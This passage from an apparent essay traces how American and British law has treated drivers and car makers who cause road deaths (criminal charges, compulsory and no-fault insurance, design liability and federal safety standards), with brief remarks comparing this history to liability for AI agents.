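The explanation also requires jurors to resemble the defendant. They might resemble a shopkeeper whose AI agent sent threats to the wrong customers, but probably not a company that builds AI models. Ordinary people do not always escape prosecution, however. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the car's human operator and not the company.

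### New York City's Right of Way Law

In 2014, New York City's council tried instead to make careless drivers easier to convict. Under its Right of Way Law, a driver who fails to take due care and injures a pedestrian or cyclist with the right of way commits a misdemeanor. The maximum penalty is 30 days in jail and a $250 fine. Prosecutors need to prove only ordinary negligence, as in tort, rather than the gross carelessness that criminal law normally requires.

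*Tort Concepts in Traffic Crimes* (Kazis, 2016) argues that everyone involved with fatal crashes in New York, including people who wanted drivers punished, had come to think about them in terms of tort. The council borrowed tort's definition of negligence to convict more drivers. The police had borrowed the tort idea that a victim's own carelessness can reduce or bar payment. Such carelessness is no defense in criminal law, but the police routinely looked for it and closed the case when they found some. In 2011 a truck driver turned without signaling, hit and killed a cyclist, Mathieu Lefevre, and left the scene. Investigators decided that Lefevre should not have been passing on the right, found error on both sides and closed the case.

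New York's highest court had meanwhile made the more serious charge, criminally negligent homicide, harder to prove. The statute defines the crime as failing to perceive a grave risk that any reasonable person would have seen. In 1990 the court ruled in favor of a truck driver who had not noticed a stopped police car with its lights flashing on a foggy night, because the crime also required blameworthy conduct that helped create the danger. In 2008, in the case of a teenager who had taken a curve too fast and killed three passengers, the court held that speeding counted only in combination with something else, such as running a red light, and that the conduct had to be "morally blameworthy". Oregon's supreme court refused to follow the 1990 ruling because it added a requirement that was not in the statute.

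Kazis offers three possible reasons why lawyers and officials think of crashes this way. They may accept some deaths as a consequence of an activity that the economy needs. They may know from their own near misses that they could have been the defendant but for luck, and not want to see themselves as almost criminals. Or campaigns by groups such as the AAA may have persuaded them that crashes are accidents. Michigan's experience is evidence that the campaigns didn't create this attitude, but they could still have helped it last.

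The police have used the Right of Way Law mostly to issue civil summonses. Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD Ticketing More Drivers for Harming People With the Right of Way* (2017) counted 74 drivers charged with the misdemeanor since the law took effect. Drivers injured 10,769 pedestrians in 2016 alone, though many of those pedestrians would not have had the right of way. The news site City Limits reported 28 arrests under the law in 2017, 33 in 2018 and 49 in 2019. Hearing officers dismissed 56% of the 2019 summonses. Police officers did not have to attend the hearings and victims usually heard nothing about them, so the driver was often the only witness. Kazis cites a report that six of the first 22 drivers arrested drove buses. This could mean that police officers went easier on people who drive as they do, but bus drivers also turn across crosswalks all day.

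Streetsblog NYC's *What Is A Life Worth In NYC?* (2026) reports that in 2023 a violation of the law was the top charge in only 33 cases, of which 14 led to fines and two to 30 days in jail. Its reporters also followed ten crashes from January 2025 in which a pedestrian died and the police had identified the driver. No driver was charged with homicide. Seven were charged with failing to yield, and the three whose cases had finished paid $50, $200 and $250, with two also given community service. Three drivers were not charged, in two cases partly because the police said that the victim had crossed against the light or stepped into the roadway. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they closely resemble the ones Kazis described a decade earlier.

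Drivers have also challenged the law itself, but the New York Court of Appeals upheld it in 2021 in the cases of a truck driver and a bus driver who had each killed someone. Judge Wilson agreed with the result but doubted whether a city could criminalize what the state had classed as an infraction since 1934. In *People v Lopez* (2025), a driver accused of killing a pedestrian in a crosswalk relied on those doubts, but the New York County Supreme Court rejected the argument. State legislators have proposed a more serious crime, "death by vehicle", that would require proof of only one traffic offense, but neither house has passed it.

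### California and Britain today

Californian prosecutors charge many more drivers, but even a conviction may not take the driver off the road. The news organization CalMatters (2025) obtained the records of about 2,600 drivers charged with vehicular manslaughter between 2019 and early 2024. Nearly 40% had a valid license. The state must revoke a license for three years after a felony conviction, but after most misdemeanor convictions the motor vehicle department decides. Nearly 200 drivers had a misdemeanor manslaughter conviction, a valid license and no recorded suspension. Vehicular manslaughter adds two points to a driver's record, a speeding ticket adds one, and it takes four in a year to lose the license. Judges can also wipe a misdemeanor manslaughter from the record through a diversion program. According to the Office of Assemblymember Petrie-Norris (2026), some drivers therefore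 get points for speeding but none for killing someone, which a bill introduced this year would change.

Britain has moved the other way and now punishes careless drivers more severely when they kill someone. Until 2008, a driver who killed through carelessness that fell short of dangerous driving faced only a careless driving charge, the same charge that applied when no one was hurt. In 1990 a van driver ran a red light and killed Mansoor Chaudhry, a 26-year-old motorcyclist. The driver received a small fine and three penalty points. Chaudhry's mother founded the charity RoadPeace, which campaigned for a charge that recognized the death. Parliament created the offense of causing death by careless driving, with a maximum sentence of five years.

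RoadPeace's *Causing Death by Careless driving* (2018) reviewed the offense's first decade. In England and Wales, the share of fatal collisions that led to a conviction for causing death rose from about one in ten in 2007 to more than one in four in 2017. Lawmakers had added the offense to catch more drivers, but campaigners feared that prosecutors would also use it for drivers who deserved the more serious charge. They may have been right in Scotland, where prosecutions for causing death by dangerous driving fell from 29 in 2007–08 to seven in 2014–15, although the numbers are small and later rose.

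Parliament has also raised the maximum sentence for the lesser crime, causing death by dangerous driving, from five years in 1956 to 14 and then, for offenses after June 28, 2022, to life, the same as for manslaughter. The Sentencing Council's guideline for England and Wales, *Causing death by dangerous driving*, sets starting points of 12 years for the worst driving, such as racing or fleeing the police, and three years for driving that was only just dangerous. Even before the maximum rose to life, 143 of the 153 people sentenced for the offense in 2020 went straight to prison, according to the Sentencing Council (2022). Clyde & Co's *The impact of extending suspended sentence eligibility on serious driving offences* (2026) explains that since March 2026 judges can suspend sentences of up to three years, up from two. A few more offenders may therefore avoid immediate prison.

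British lawmakers were therefore able to raise penalties again, decades after juries had been reluctant to convict drivers of manslaughter. The comparison with New York is not exact, since one set of figures covers people convicted of a grave offense and the other covers all the drivers in a handful of crashes. But it does show that a country where many people drive does not have to be lenient with drivers who kill.

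### Are light sentences justified?

Many people who kill with cars have made a mistake that most drivers make at some point. The Sentencing Council's *Sentencing for causing death by driving* (2023) notes that blame in careless driving cases varies enormously, and that at the lowest end a driver may only have misjudged a speed. A prison sentence for that would fall on someone who meant no harm, is no more dangerous than the people who sentence him, and is probably horrified by what happened.

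Bell asked the Commons to imagine two equally bad drivers. One hits a young person, who recovers, and the other hits a frail old person, who dies. The first driver would probably pay a fine, while the second might well go to prison. Bell thought criminal law had progressed from punishing results to punishing guilt, and that the 1956 law had reversed this progress. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where we blame people for outcomes they did not fully control.

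Long sentences may also save few lives. A driver who looks down at a phone does not expect to hit anyone, so he is not weighing five years in prison against fourteen. If he did expect it, the prospect of killing someone or dying himself would stop him sooner than the law would. *Punishing drivers who kill* (Cunningham, 2007) cites Australian research in which young people said that the possible death of a friend or bystander deterred them from joyriding more than detention did. Cunningham opposed the careless driving offense and wanted lawmakers to concentrate on making roads safer. New York City's record gives this view some support. The New York City Department of Transportation's *Traffic Deaths Reach All-time Low* reports 205 deaths in 2025, the fewest since records began in 1910 and down 31% since the city launched its Vision Zero safety program in 2014. The city rarely prosecutes drivers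 who kill, so most of the decline must have come from something other than severe punishment.

Marples replied to Bell that ordinary people would be outraged if the law ignored consequences. He asked whether firing a revolver toward the door of the chamber and killing six people was no worse than hitting the lights. The example is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who fires a gun toward a doorway has chosen to risk killing, unlike a driver who misjudges a gap. James Chuter Ede, a former home secretary, argued more practically that the public would take repeal as a sign that Parliament no longer minded road deaths, then nearly 7,000 a year.

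A better reply is that the argument from luck does not in itself favor leniency, because the law could treat two equally guilty drivers alike by punishing the lucky one more. MacDermot accepted this and offered to raise the penalty for dangerous driving. The University of Leicester's *Will new rules for drivers in England prevent deaths on the road?* similarly criticizes recent policy for increasing penalties for deaths while doing little about the bad driving that leads to them. Luck also affects other crimes, as when a punch happens to kill, but courts do not usually treat it as a reason to impose only a small fine.

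Courts also do not seem to have routinely imprisoned careless drivers for momentary lapses, as some had feared they would. RoadPeace found no evidence of excessive sentences in the first ten years of the careless driving offense. RoadPeace speaks for bereaved families and might be slow to call a sentence excessive, but only between 19% and 32% of those convicted each year from 2010 to 2017 in England and Wales went to prison.

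Some drivers also received lenient treatment for more than a momentary lapse. Trevor Cook had two citations for running red lights, two speeding tickets and two previous collisions when he drove through a stop sign in California at more than 100 miles an hour in 2022 and killed a man on his way to work. He pleaded no contest to felony manslaughter, and a month later the state issued him a license. Doubts about whether prison deters people don't justify letting such a driver keep driving, because taking away his license can protect others even if it deters nobody. Nearly 400 of the drivers whose records CalMatters obtained, or about 15%, got a ticket or were in another collision after the fatal crash.

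## Compulsory insurance in Massachusetts and what followed

Even when no jury would convict a careless driver, his victim could win a civil suit, but winning did the victim little good if the driver had no money. In 1927 Massachusetts became the first state to require car owners to carry insurance. Compulsory and voluntary insurance got many more victims paid. Insurance also moved most claims from the courts to insurers' offices, where the driver had little part in the outcome and nobody had to decide whether he had done wrong.

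### The Massachusetts law

From January 1927, Massachusetts registered a car only if its owner had cover of at least $5,000 for injury to one person and $10,000 for everyone hurt in one accident. Owners could post a bond or deposit $5,000 instead, but nearly all bought insurance. The policy had to cover only injuries, and only those on public roads, according to Constable's *Compulsory Automobile Insurance*, an actuary's account of how insurers prepared for the law.

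The compulsory policy protected victims better than ordinary policies did. Elsewhere, an insurer could refuse to pay if a 13-year-old had been driving or the owner had failed to report the accident. In Massachusetts, the insurer had to pay the victim anyway and then try to recover the money from its customer (Blanchard, *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts*, 1936). Car insurance had begun as a way for wealthy drivers to protect their assets, but the state's highest court said in 1937 that compulsory insurance existed to compensate the injured (Robinette, *Two Roads Diverge for Civil Recourse Theory*, 2013).

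Massachusetts's attorney general and insurance commissioner recommended compulsory insurance in 1920, but a commission appointed under a 1921 resolution rejected it, partly because it might increase injuries. The commission preferred to give victims a lien, or legal claim, on the car that hit them. One member of the legislative committee that drafted the 1925 law still preferred the lien. Opponents tried twice that year to put the law to a popular vote, but they withdrew one petition and the other did not meet the legal requirements.

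The law gave insurers every car owner in the state as a customer, but it also let the state set their prices and made them justify turning anyone away. Insurers asked for an extra 15% in the first year's rates to cover claims they expected the law to cause, but the commissioner allowed only a small increase, for expenses. Over the first nine years, claims exceeded the amount the rates provided for them by $16.2 million, or 13%. Shareholder-owned companies lost money, though the largest mutual insurer had lower costs and regularly returned 20% of premiums to its customers. Politicians kept pressing for lower rates, and one commissioner, Wesley Monk, resigned rather than set rates he thought were too low.

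The premiums did little to reward careful driving. In 1934 the commissioner advised against discounts for good drivers, saying they had not reduced accidents in other states. Premiums depended much more on location. In 1936 the owner of a cheap car paid $78.15 in Chelsea, next to Boston, and $27.50 in Pittsfield, at the other end of the state. Insurers also had trouble dropping customers they considered dangerous. Drivers appealed 18,628 cancellations between 1930 and 1935, and the appeal board upheld only 37% of those cancellations.

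In Massachusetts, the number of claims per insured car rose by 38.9% between 1927 and 1933, compared with 8.9% in ten other states, while the average cost of a claim fell by 13.9%. Blanchard thought the law was probably responsible for the increase in claims but could not say how much of it was due to fraud. Some of the additional claims may have come from people with genuine injuries who now knew that the other driver had insurance. Constable's colleagues believed that victims had previously settled for less when a cheap car hit them, because they assumed its owner could not pay more.

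The law had no visible effect on traffic deaths. Between 1926 and 1935, deaths relative to gasoline consumption fell by 32% in Massachusetts, 25% in the rest of New England, and 28% in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania combined. This comparison is rough and could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

For decades few states followed Massachusetts. Connecticut's law, also in force from 1927, generally made drivers prove that they could pay only after they had been in an accident, so it did not help the victim of that first accident. Other states preferred this weaker kind of law. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) lists only New York and North Carolina as having joined Massachusetts by 1970. The number of states with compulsory insurance reached 22 by 1975 and 45 by 1997. Compulsory insurance therefore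 came too late in most of the country to explain why Americans had stopped treating road deaths as killings, although many drivers had bought insurance voluntarily, which may have contributed to the change.

### The Columbia plan of 1932

A committee of academics, lawyers and social scientists working under Columbia University collected thousands of closed claims to find out who got paid. Robinette reports the results.

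| Victim's injury | Received money from an insured driver | Received money from an uninsured driver |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% of 2,500 cases | 27% of 900 cases |
| Permanent disability | 96% of 192 cases | 21% of 90 cases |

In most states at the time, victims could recover nothing if their own carelessness had contributed to the crash. Insurers who paid 86% or 96% of claimants were evidently not applying that rule strictly. The committee remarked that liability without fault "seems almost to be recognized." Some people with hopeless cases may never have made a claim. That would raise both sets of figures, but it would not explain why victims of uninsured drivers did so much worse.

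The committee proposed to make payment regardless of fault the official rule. Every owner would carry insurance that paid anyone his car injured, except himself and whoever was driving it. If two cars collided, each owner's insurer would pay for the passengers in that owner's car and for the owner or driver of the other car. Victims would receive a share of their lost earnings, on the same scale as injured workers, and a special board would decide disputes. In return, victims would give up the right to sue.

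The casualty insurers' association opposed the plan, and its counsel, Sherman, set out the case in *Grounds for Opposing the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*. He objected that a drunk who ran into a careful driver would collect from the careful driver's insurance, as would a robber who dashed into traffic while escaping. Sherman thought this would produce a "regime of individual irresponsibility" and more accidents. He also argued that a scale based on wages did not suit children or housewives, and that the family of a successful executive might receive less than a tenth or a fifth of its loss. New York's scheme for injured workers had needed 439,000 hearings in 1930, and Sherman expected car claims to be harder to settle.

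The two sides also disagreed about the price. The committee estimated that its insurance would cost 1.61 times as much as the Massachusetts kind. Sherman replied that making insurance compulsory could itself nearly double the cost in crowded cities, so drivers in New York City might pay about 3.2 times (1.61 × 2) what they were paying. Blanchard's figures give little support for a near doubling, since the cost of claims per car rose by 31% in Massachusetts between 1927 and 1934 and by 29% in the rest of the country. But his figures start after the law took effect, so they would not show an immediate jump.

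Sherman's moral objection is hard to reconcile with insurers' practice at the time, since they already paid most claimants without proof of fault. But insurers could still offer a careless claimant less or refuse a drunk one altogether, and the plan would have removed that discretion. No American state adopted the plan. In 1946, Saskatchewan introduced the first no-fault scheme in North America.

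### How claims became routine

Robinette's main source on how insurers handled claims is *Settled Out of Court* (1970) by H. Laurence Ross. Ross interviewed 67 adjusters (the employees who investigate and settle claims) and their supervisors at three insurers. He also accompanied adjusters on their rounds for about 30 days and analyzed 2,216 injury claims that one of the insurers had closed in two months of 1962.

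Supervisors mostly wanted adjusters to close cases quickly, and the easiest way to close a claim was to pay it. Adjusters sorted crashes into types, such as rear-end collisions and red-light cases, and asked whether either driver had broken a traffic rule instead of whether a driver had taken reasonable care. For routine injuries they multiplied the medical bills, often by three, so someone with $400 in bills could expect an offer of around $1,200. If the claimant's case on fault was weak, they offered less, though rarely less than the medical bills.

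Drivers played little part in this process. Alfred Conard and colleagues studied Michigan crashes in 1964 and found that a third of the drivers they surveyed did not know whether the plaintiff had received a settlement. Lawyers for the injured also became part of the routine. From the late 1940s they exchanged information on settlements through a national association. Some traded cases with adjusters, accepting half the value of one claim in return for half the value of another, or settled many claims in a single deal.

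Nora Freeman Engstrom has described a later stage, in which law firms she calls settlement mills find clients through heavy advertising, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1977, and settle their claims in bulk. Staff who are not lawyers do much of the negotiating. An employee of one firm told Engstrom that the only thing it ever investigated was whether somebody had insurance. Ordinary injury firms take about 2.8% of their car cases to a verdict, whereas the rates she calculated for several mills ranged from 0.2% to 0.5%. By 2011 she had documented only 12 such firms, in ten states, and their share of all claims is unknown.

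Robinette uses this evidence against John Goldberg's view that a person who sues is seeking redress from a wrongdoer. In most cases two professionals agree on a going rate, though Goldberg's view may describe the few that reach a jury. Goldberg and his co-author Benjamin Zipursky accept that this practice could weaken tort law as a public way of setting standards of conduct. But the going rates are somewhat related to what juries have awarded, so the law of negligence still indirectly influences people who never go to court.

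*Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents* (Baker, 2008) reports that drivers also almost never pay any of their own money, even when the victim's loss exceeds the policy limit. This finding comes from interviews with lawyers in Florida and Connecticut, not a count of payments. Insurance thus evens out much of the luck that Ronald Bell complained of in the House of Commons, because the premiums of careless drivers who hit nobody help pay for the harm done by equally careless drivers who hit someone. Drivers who hit someone may pay somewhat more for insurance afterward, but most settlements involve no admission of fault, and many leave no public record.

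Baker found three kinds of driver who are more likely to pay something themselves: drunk drivers, people with substantial assets who bought too little insurance, and some who cause a death or terrible injury. Victims and their families sometimes pursue these drivers to make them suffer. Insurance therefore let people reserve blame for the cases that made them especially angry.

### The no-fault laws of the 1970s

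In 1965 the law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell revived the idea of paying crash victims regardless of fault. They observed, as the Columbia committee had, that insurers already gave nearly everyone partial compensation. Massachusetts adopted the first American no-fault law in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975.

Under these laws, a driver who breaks her wrist in a crash claims her medical bills and lost wages from her own insurer, no matter who caused the crash. She can sue the other driver only if her injury passes a threshold, which may be a dollar amount or a type of injury, such as permanent disfigurement. Where the threshold is only a few hundred dollars, most injuries pass it and the system works much like ordinary tort law. Some other states added no-fault benefits without restricting lawsuits.

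No-fault insurance had seemed inevitable, but within a decade it seemed finished, as Engstrom recounts in *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise* (2012). The number of no-fault states had fallen to 14 by 1997 and 12 by 2015. Engstrom (2015), in *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort*, finds that claims kept moving out of no-fault schemes and back into the courts. The schemes became slower and more combative, and more claimants hired lawyers, while informal settlement, which no legislature had created, held up better.

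### Why driving escaped strict liability

Widespread insurance could have supported strict liability for driving, because insurers could have spread the cost among drivers. But American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both abnormally dangerous and uncommon. *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* (Shill 2020) argues that driving is exempt only because it is so common, since few activities kill more Americans.

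Defenders of this exception usually argue that drivers expose one another to similar risks and share the benefits, so none of them has a special claim against a careful driver. This is reasonable for two motorists, but a pedestrian poses almost no danger to a car. She also has to prove that the driver was careless, and if she dies, the driver may be the only witness. Steven Shavell, whose work Shill cites, would drop the exception and apply strict liability to any sufficiently dangerous activity, because that could reduce the harm from common activities as well as rare ones.

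In 1935 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a driver who broke certain rules of the road was liable for any resulting injury, whether or not he had been negligent. Insurers priced the extra risk at $6.50 a year for a private car, about a tenth of what the owner of a cheap car in Boston was paying for insurance. The legislature abolished the new liability in February 1936, before anyone could learn whether it made drivers more careful.

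The exception favors any dangerous technology that spreads quickly, because the technology may already be in common use by the time a court has to decide whether it is abnormally dangerous. AI agents could soon be in common use.

### Does insurance make driving more dangerous?

The 1921 commission had feared that compulsory insurance might lead to more injuries, an example of moral hazard, but Blanchard thought insurance had no appreciable effect on how safely people drove. Cohen and Dehejia tested for such an effect with data from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for 1970 to 1998, when most states adopted compulsory insurance and some adopted no-fault.

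A high death rate may itself persuade people to buy insurance, so Cohen and Dehejia could not rely on comparing places that had many uninsured drivers with places that had few. They instead used the compulsory insurance laws as what economists call an instrument. Such a law pushes some people into buying insurance for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the roads are, so if deaths then rise compared with states that have no such law, the insurance is a likely cause. Cohen and Dehejia left out states and years with no-fault rules, and allowed for income, unemployment, crime, lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

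The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. Each fall of one percentage point was estimated to increase deaths by about 2%. Multiplying the two figures suggests that a typical compulsory insurance law increased deaths by about 5%.

But Cohen and Dehejia found no clear effect when they looked directly at deaths under the laws. One estimate showed a fall and another, limited to a four-year window around each law's adoption, showed a rise, but neither was statistically significant. When they separated the laws from their enforcement, they found that the laws increased deaths while enforcement reduced them. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which offset some of the harm. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because the 2% figure comes from the laws' overall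 effect on deaths and should already include any such offset. The calculations may also cover different years, since the data on uninsured drivers start only in 1976. The 2% estimate is hard to rely on while the more direct evidence is so mixed.

Their result for no-fault is somewhat stronger. Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, and estimated that no-fault increased deaths by about 6%, or between 2,400 and 3,200 American lives a year. Deaths also rose more in states with stricter limits on lawsuits, which would be expected if the limits were the cause. In the four-year window, however, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Shill notes that the version of the study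 published in 2004 put the increase at about 10%.

Researchers disagree about whether no-fault insurance increases fatal accidents. Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that it had caused between 376 and 1,009 additional fatal accidents in the states that adopted it from 1971 to 1975. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more years of data and found the opposite. Two other American studies found no significant effect. Richard Derrig and colleagues, who conducted one of them, also found no significant effect from compulsory insurance. A 2001 American study found that no-fault increased fatal accidents, as did studies of Quebec and of Australia and New Zealand.

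It is also unclear why no-fault would make insured drivers much less careful. If Baker is right that they almost never pay victims out of their own pockets, protecting them from lawsuits saves them little money. But they may not know that. Baker reports that lawyers and insurers routinely let defendants believe they could lose their own money, and fear of such a loss could make drivers more careful. An increase in deaths under no-fault is therefore plausible, but I would not treat the 6% figure as established.

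### What the minimum policy pays

In 2018, the most common state insurance minimum for injury to one person was $25,000, according to Shill. The strictest states required $50,000. Florida did not require injury liability coverage, and New Hampshire did not require drivers to have any insurance. The Massachusetts minimum in 1927 was $5,000, but consumer prices rose about fourteenfold between then and 2018, so it was worth more than $25,000 in 2018 dollars.

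In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.6 million when deciding whether safety measures were worth their cost. By that measure, if a driver with a $25,000 policy kills a pedestrian, the policy covers about 0.26% of the loss. A $50,000 policy would cover about 0.52%, and a $100,000 policy, which Baker describes as the middle-class norm, would cover about 1%.

The department's figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not what a court would award, and it is much larger than most families' financial loss from a death. The $200,000 loss of the woman with the shattered hip is a fairer test of the minimum policy, which would pay her 12.5% of it. Her own insurance might pay some of the rest. She could also sue the driver for it, but plaintiffs seldom pursue a driver beyond his policy limit, so the minimum often caps what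 a serious injury costs the driver who caused it.

For smaller injuries the minimum coverage is often enough, since it is more than the average award at trial. These victims have gained the most from insurance. The Columbia committee's figures suggest that victims were at least three times as likely to be paid if the driver was insured. Routine settlement also meant that most victims were paid sooner and avoided a trial they might have lost. Blanchard had no doubt that the Massachusetts law had secured payment for many just claims that would otherwise have gone unpaid, and he thought it had succeeded in making motorists financially responsible. He did not think it had made anyone safer, and said that nobody should judge it as a safety measure.

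## How car makers came to answer for design

For decades, drivers and their insurers paid for most crashes, so few people had reason to ask whether a different car would have done less harm. Courts also focused on the driver. In 1905, an unlicensed 19-year-old drove a borrowed car into a crowd of children in Atlanta and killed nine-year-old Branch Lewis. His mother sued the car's owner and the garage that kept it, arguing that a car was as dangerous as dynamite or a ferocious animal. The Georgia Court of Appeals replied in 1907 that people should fear "the ferocity of those who drive them." Jain argues in *Dangerous Instrumentality* (2004) that such rulings established the car as an ordinary object that did harm only when someone drove it badly. By the 1910s, safety officials were focusing on driver education and traffic engineering.

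### The broken wheel

Car makers had a second protection. Under an old rule, a person injured by a carelessly made product could generally sue the manufacturer only if he had bought it directly from the manufacturer. Courts made exceptions for poisons, explosives and a few other dangerous products. Because car makers sold through dealers, the rule left most motorists with no claim against them.

*Unmanageable Risks* (2005) recounts the case of Donald MacPherson, who bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady, New York, in May 1910. He was driving at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier and had not tested it. The supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels, and none had previously turned out to be made of bad wood.

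MacPherson won in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), where Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals set two conditions for a manufacturer's duty of care to people who had not bought from it. The product had to be likely to endanger life if made carelessly, and the manufacturer had to know that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again. A three-seat car that could go 50 miles an hour met both. Cardozo pointed out that Buick's argument would have protected only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. He left open whether MacPherson could have sued the wheel company, a question that now also arises for companies whose AI models go into other firms' products.

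The ruling took decades to spread. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) describes how New York's intermediate courts slowed its progress and how courts in Massachusetts and Mississippi resisted it. The ruling mainly helped people whose cars had broken. People badly injured in a crash by a car that had worked exactly as its designers intended still had little chance of recovering anything from the maker.

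### Did makers have to plan for collisions?

Roy Evans was crossing an intersection in a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon when another car hit it from the left. The side of the station wagon collapsed and killed him. The wagon's X-shaped frame had no side rails, and his widow claimed that rails would have given him more protection. General Motors had advertised the "solid steel side rails" on its 1959 Oldsmobile as added protection.

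In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Evans's claim by two votes to one. The majority held that General Motors only had to make the car fit for its intended purpose, which did not include collisions, even though the company could foresee them. The majority added that the company also knew people sometimes drove into water, but nobody expected it to fit pontoons. It left the question of whether to require safer cars to legislators. Judge Kiley dissented, noting that more than 45,000 Americans were dying in traffic each year. He would have let a jury decide whether the car's frame gave reasonable protection.

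The pontoon comparison leaves out how often cars crash. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in a crash that injured or killed someone. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. According to his complaint, the shaft was a solid rod that began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tires and ended directly in front of the driver.

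The court rejected General Motors' argument that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy in a collision. It reasoned that people bought cars to drive on crowded roads, where collisions were "statistically inevitable," so a maker had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. It also quoted one of the company's safety engineers, who had written in 1962 that car structures had to be evaluated for two-car collisions.

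The court limited the new duty. It based the duty on negligence, not strict liability, and did not require makers to build a crash-proof car. A maker had to pay only for the additional injury that its design caused. If a crash would have caused $50,000 of injury in a reasonably designed car but caused $200,000 in the Corvair, General Motors would owe the $150,000 difference. The company objected that juries would find this difference hard to work out. In many crashes they would, but the court thought that was no reason to leave the injured person with nothing. It sent Larsen's case back to the lower court without deciding whether the steering shaft was defective.

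Other courts gradually followed. As late as 1974 the Fourth Circuit had to set out both rules, because Virginia had no binding precedent on the question. The Seventh Circuit abandoned its *Evans* ruling in 1977.

### Nader and the 1966 act

Congress acted before Larsen won his appeal. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused the car industry of blaming drivers for deaths that better design could have prevented. In the first chapter he criticized the rear suspension of General Motors' early Corvair. The company hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologized to him at a Senate hearing. The episode made the book famous. A federal study in 1972 found that the Corvair handled about as well as comparable cars, so Nader may have been wrong about it, but his argument about design did not depend on that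 one model.

President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966. It let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars, and the first took effect in January 1968. With the act, Congress answered the question that the *Evans* majority had left to legislators. It stated that it wanted to protect the public both from unreasonable risks of accidents and from unreasonable risks of death or injury when accidents happened.

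The steering column is a good test of whether lawsuits or legislation did more to change design. Car makers made collapsible columns standard on most 1967 models, after the congressional hearings and once a law looked inevitable. By the time the Eighth Circuit ruled in March 1968, they had already begun to replace the kind of shaft that injured Larsen. Fear of future lawsuits may have contributed, but the prospect of regulation is a more likely explanation, because the leading appeals court decision at the time favored the makers.

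### How many lives safer cars have saved

NHTSA, the agency that now sets the standards, works backward from actual deaths to estimate how many lives safety technologies have saved. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* illustrates the method with 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in frontal collisions in cars with 1960 technology. NHTSA first measures how well each device works, typically by comparing crashes of cars built just before a model got the device with crashes of the same model built just after. It then applies the device's effect to the deaths that remain.

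| Technology added | Estimated reduction in remaining deaths | Deaths left | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | – |
| Energy-absorbing steering column | 12.1% | 879 | 121 |
| Three-point seat belt, worn by every driver | 42% | 510 | 369 |
| Frontal airbag | 25.3% | 381 | 129 |

NHTSA runs this calculation in reverse. If 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions in modern cars, the agency estimates that 1,000 would have died in 1960 cars without belts, so the three devices saved 619 lives.

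*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. It attributes 552,174 of these, or 64%, to federal standards and the rest to improvements that makers adopted voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, misreports the study by crediting the standards with all 860,000.

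Even the lower figure depends on a guess about what makers would have done without the standards. Makers sometimes improved cars voluntarily because they expected a rule, as they did with steering columns, so the standards may deserve more than 64% of the credit in some years. The model also assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars, so it overstates the savings if drivers take more risks when they feel protected. Jensen reported for the news site FairWarning that NHTSA has acknowledged that no database could produce an exact count.

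Drivers and state legislators also deserve some of the credit. Seat belts accounted for 15,485 of the 27,621 lives that Kahane estimates were saved in 2012, but they protect only people who wear them. Belt use rose from less than 15% in 1983 to more than 80% by 2007. The steepest rise in lives saved came in the mid-to-late 1980s, when states passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts.

Despite these doubts, the standards are worth their cost. Simons and colleagues estimate that the standards cost $586 billion and produced $10.9 trillion in benefits, including avoided losses in quality of life. The benefits would still exceed the cost if they were only a tenth of that estimate.

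### The ignition switch

A federal regulator can still miss a deadly defect. NHTSA missed one in the ignition switch of Brooke Melton's Chevrolet Cobalt. The switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving.

NHTSA had most of the evidence by 2007. A state trooper who investigated a fatal crash in Wisconsin had linked the switch to the airbags, but the agency did not follow up, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US House of Representatives Energy and Commerce Committee review* (2014). Indiana University's report to NHTSA on the same crash mentioned a General Motors bulletin warning dealers that the switches could unexpectedly shut off engines. HeraldNet's *House panel* reports that NHTSA's investigators told the committee they had not known about the bulletin until after the recall. They also did not understand how the newer airbags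 worked. When someone at the agency proposed an investigation, NHTSA turned it down because complaints about the cars were no more common than those about similar models.

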